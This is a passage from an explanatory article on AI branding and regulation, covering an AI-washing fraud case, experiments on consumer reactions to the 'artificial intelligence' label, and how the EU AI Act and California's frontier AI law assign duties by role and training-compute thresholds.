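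In a more extreme case, federal prosecutors criminally charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, in April 2025. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The SEC also sued Saniger, and Farran writes that the agency's enforcement against AI washing had increased by mid-2026.

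The legal risk comes from specific statements that investors can check, such as who owns a model or how many orders it handles without human help. Neither case challenged the firm's right to call itself an AI company. Allbirds could legally become NewBird AI before it had any AI business, as long as it told shareholders the truth about its plans.

### When customers see the label

Customers may react to the name differently from investors. Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu tested customers' reactions in experiments with more than 1,000 American adults, published in 2024. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the words "artificial intelligence". The people who saw those words said they were less likely to buy the television.

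The researchers found an effect in the same direction across eight categories of products and services. It was stronger for purchases that people considered risky, such as medical devices and financial services, where a failure could harm their health or lose them their savings. Participants' answers suggested that the label reduced their emotional trust in the product, which made them less willing to buy it.

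The experiments measured what people said they would do, not what they paid for, and the label didn't tell them how AI would benefit them. They may have seen a television with "artificial intelligence" as an ordinary television with one more part that could fail, whereas a marketer who buys Higgsfield's clips knows what the AI saves. The finding therefore doesn't imply that people avoid AI products, which hundreds of millions of them use. It does give sellers of ordinary goods a reason to describe what the product does without mentioning AI. A company could sensibly do that in its advertisements while emphasising AI to its shareholders.

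### Legal duties follow what a company does

In October 2026 Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, as SpaceXSI, after President Trump promoted "Super Intelligence" as a replacement for "AI". International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename a Company* (2026) noted that no company statement or filing had confirmed the change. SpaceXAI trains some of the world's largest models, and changing its name would not remove any of its duties under the main AI laws.

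The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, is whoever develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also test it for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

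A deployer uses an AI system in its professional work, and the deployer's duties depend mostly on how it uses the system. For example, an advertising agency that makes a realistic fake video of a real person generally has to disclose that the video is artificial.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to far fewer companies. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

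| Legal category | What puts a company in it | Anthropic, which trains models | Higgsfield, an aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider of a general-purpose model | Offering its own model, usually one above 10²³ operations | Yes | Not for the models it resells |
| EU provider of a model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Not for the models it resells |
| EU deployer | Using an AI system at work | Yes, when its staff do so | Yes, when its staff do so |
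| California frontier developer | Training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| California large frontier developer | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Yes | Almost certainly not |

A rough estimate shows how much training costs differ between the thresholds. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training with 10²³ operations takes about 69,000 chip-hours and costs about $140,000. The cost is $14 million for 10²⁵ operations and $140 million for 10²⁶. Before August 2026 Higgsfield had raised only $138 million in total, so it could hardly have trained a frontier model as California defines one. Its revenue makes no difference, because the $500 million test applies only to companies that have trained such a model.

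In Europe, however, Higgsfield is the provider of an AI system as well as a deployer, because it builds a service around other companies' models and sells it under its own name. The Act therefore requires it to mark generated video in a way that software can detect. ByteDance remains responsible for Seedance as a model, Higgsfield for the service, and the advertising agency for how it uses the clip. Runway has both ByteDance's and Higgsfield's roles, since it almost certainly spent more than $140,000 on training Gen-4.5 and also resells Seedance.

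Higgsfield's position could change if it retrained H3. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Cursor probably passed that threshold with Composer 2.5. If the 85% of the work it described as its own refers to computing power, Cursor used at least 85 ÷ 15 ≈ 5.7 times as much as the original Kimi model needed. A company can therefore start by renting models and later take on a model maker's duties without changing its name or customers.

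A company can train its own AI and still fall outside the guidelines, which exclude models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, even if their training passed 10²³ operations. HeyGen, for example, trains its own AI, but an avatar model might qualify for that exclusion.

Thresholds based on computing power also become less reliable as training methods improve. According to Kaplan, many 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models could be among the most capable in the world without being "frontier models" under California law, so Anthropic would not have to publish the report required for each new frontier model. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer because of its larger models.

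If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year, below California's threshold but above Europe's. After two years it will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴, below both. The European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, but California's legislators would have to change the definition to cover such a model.
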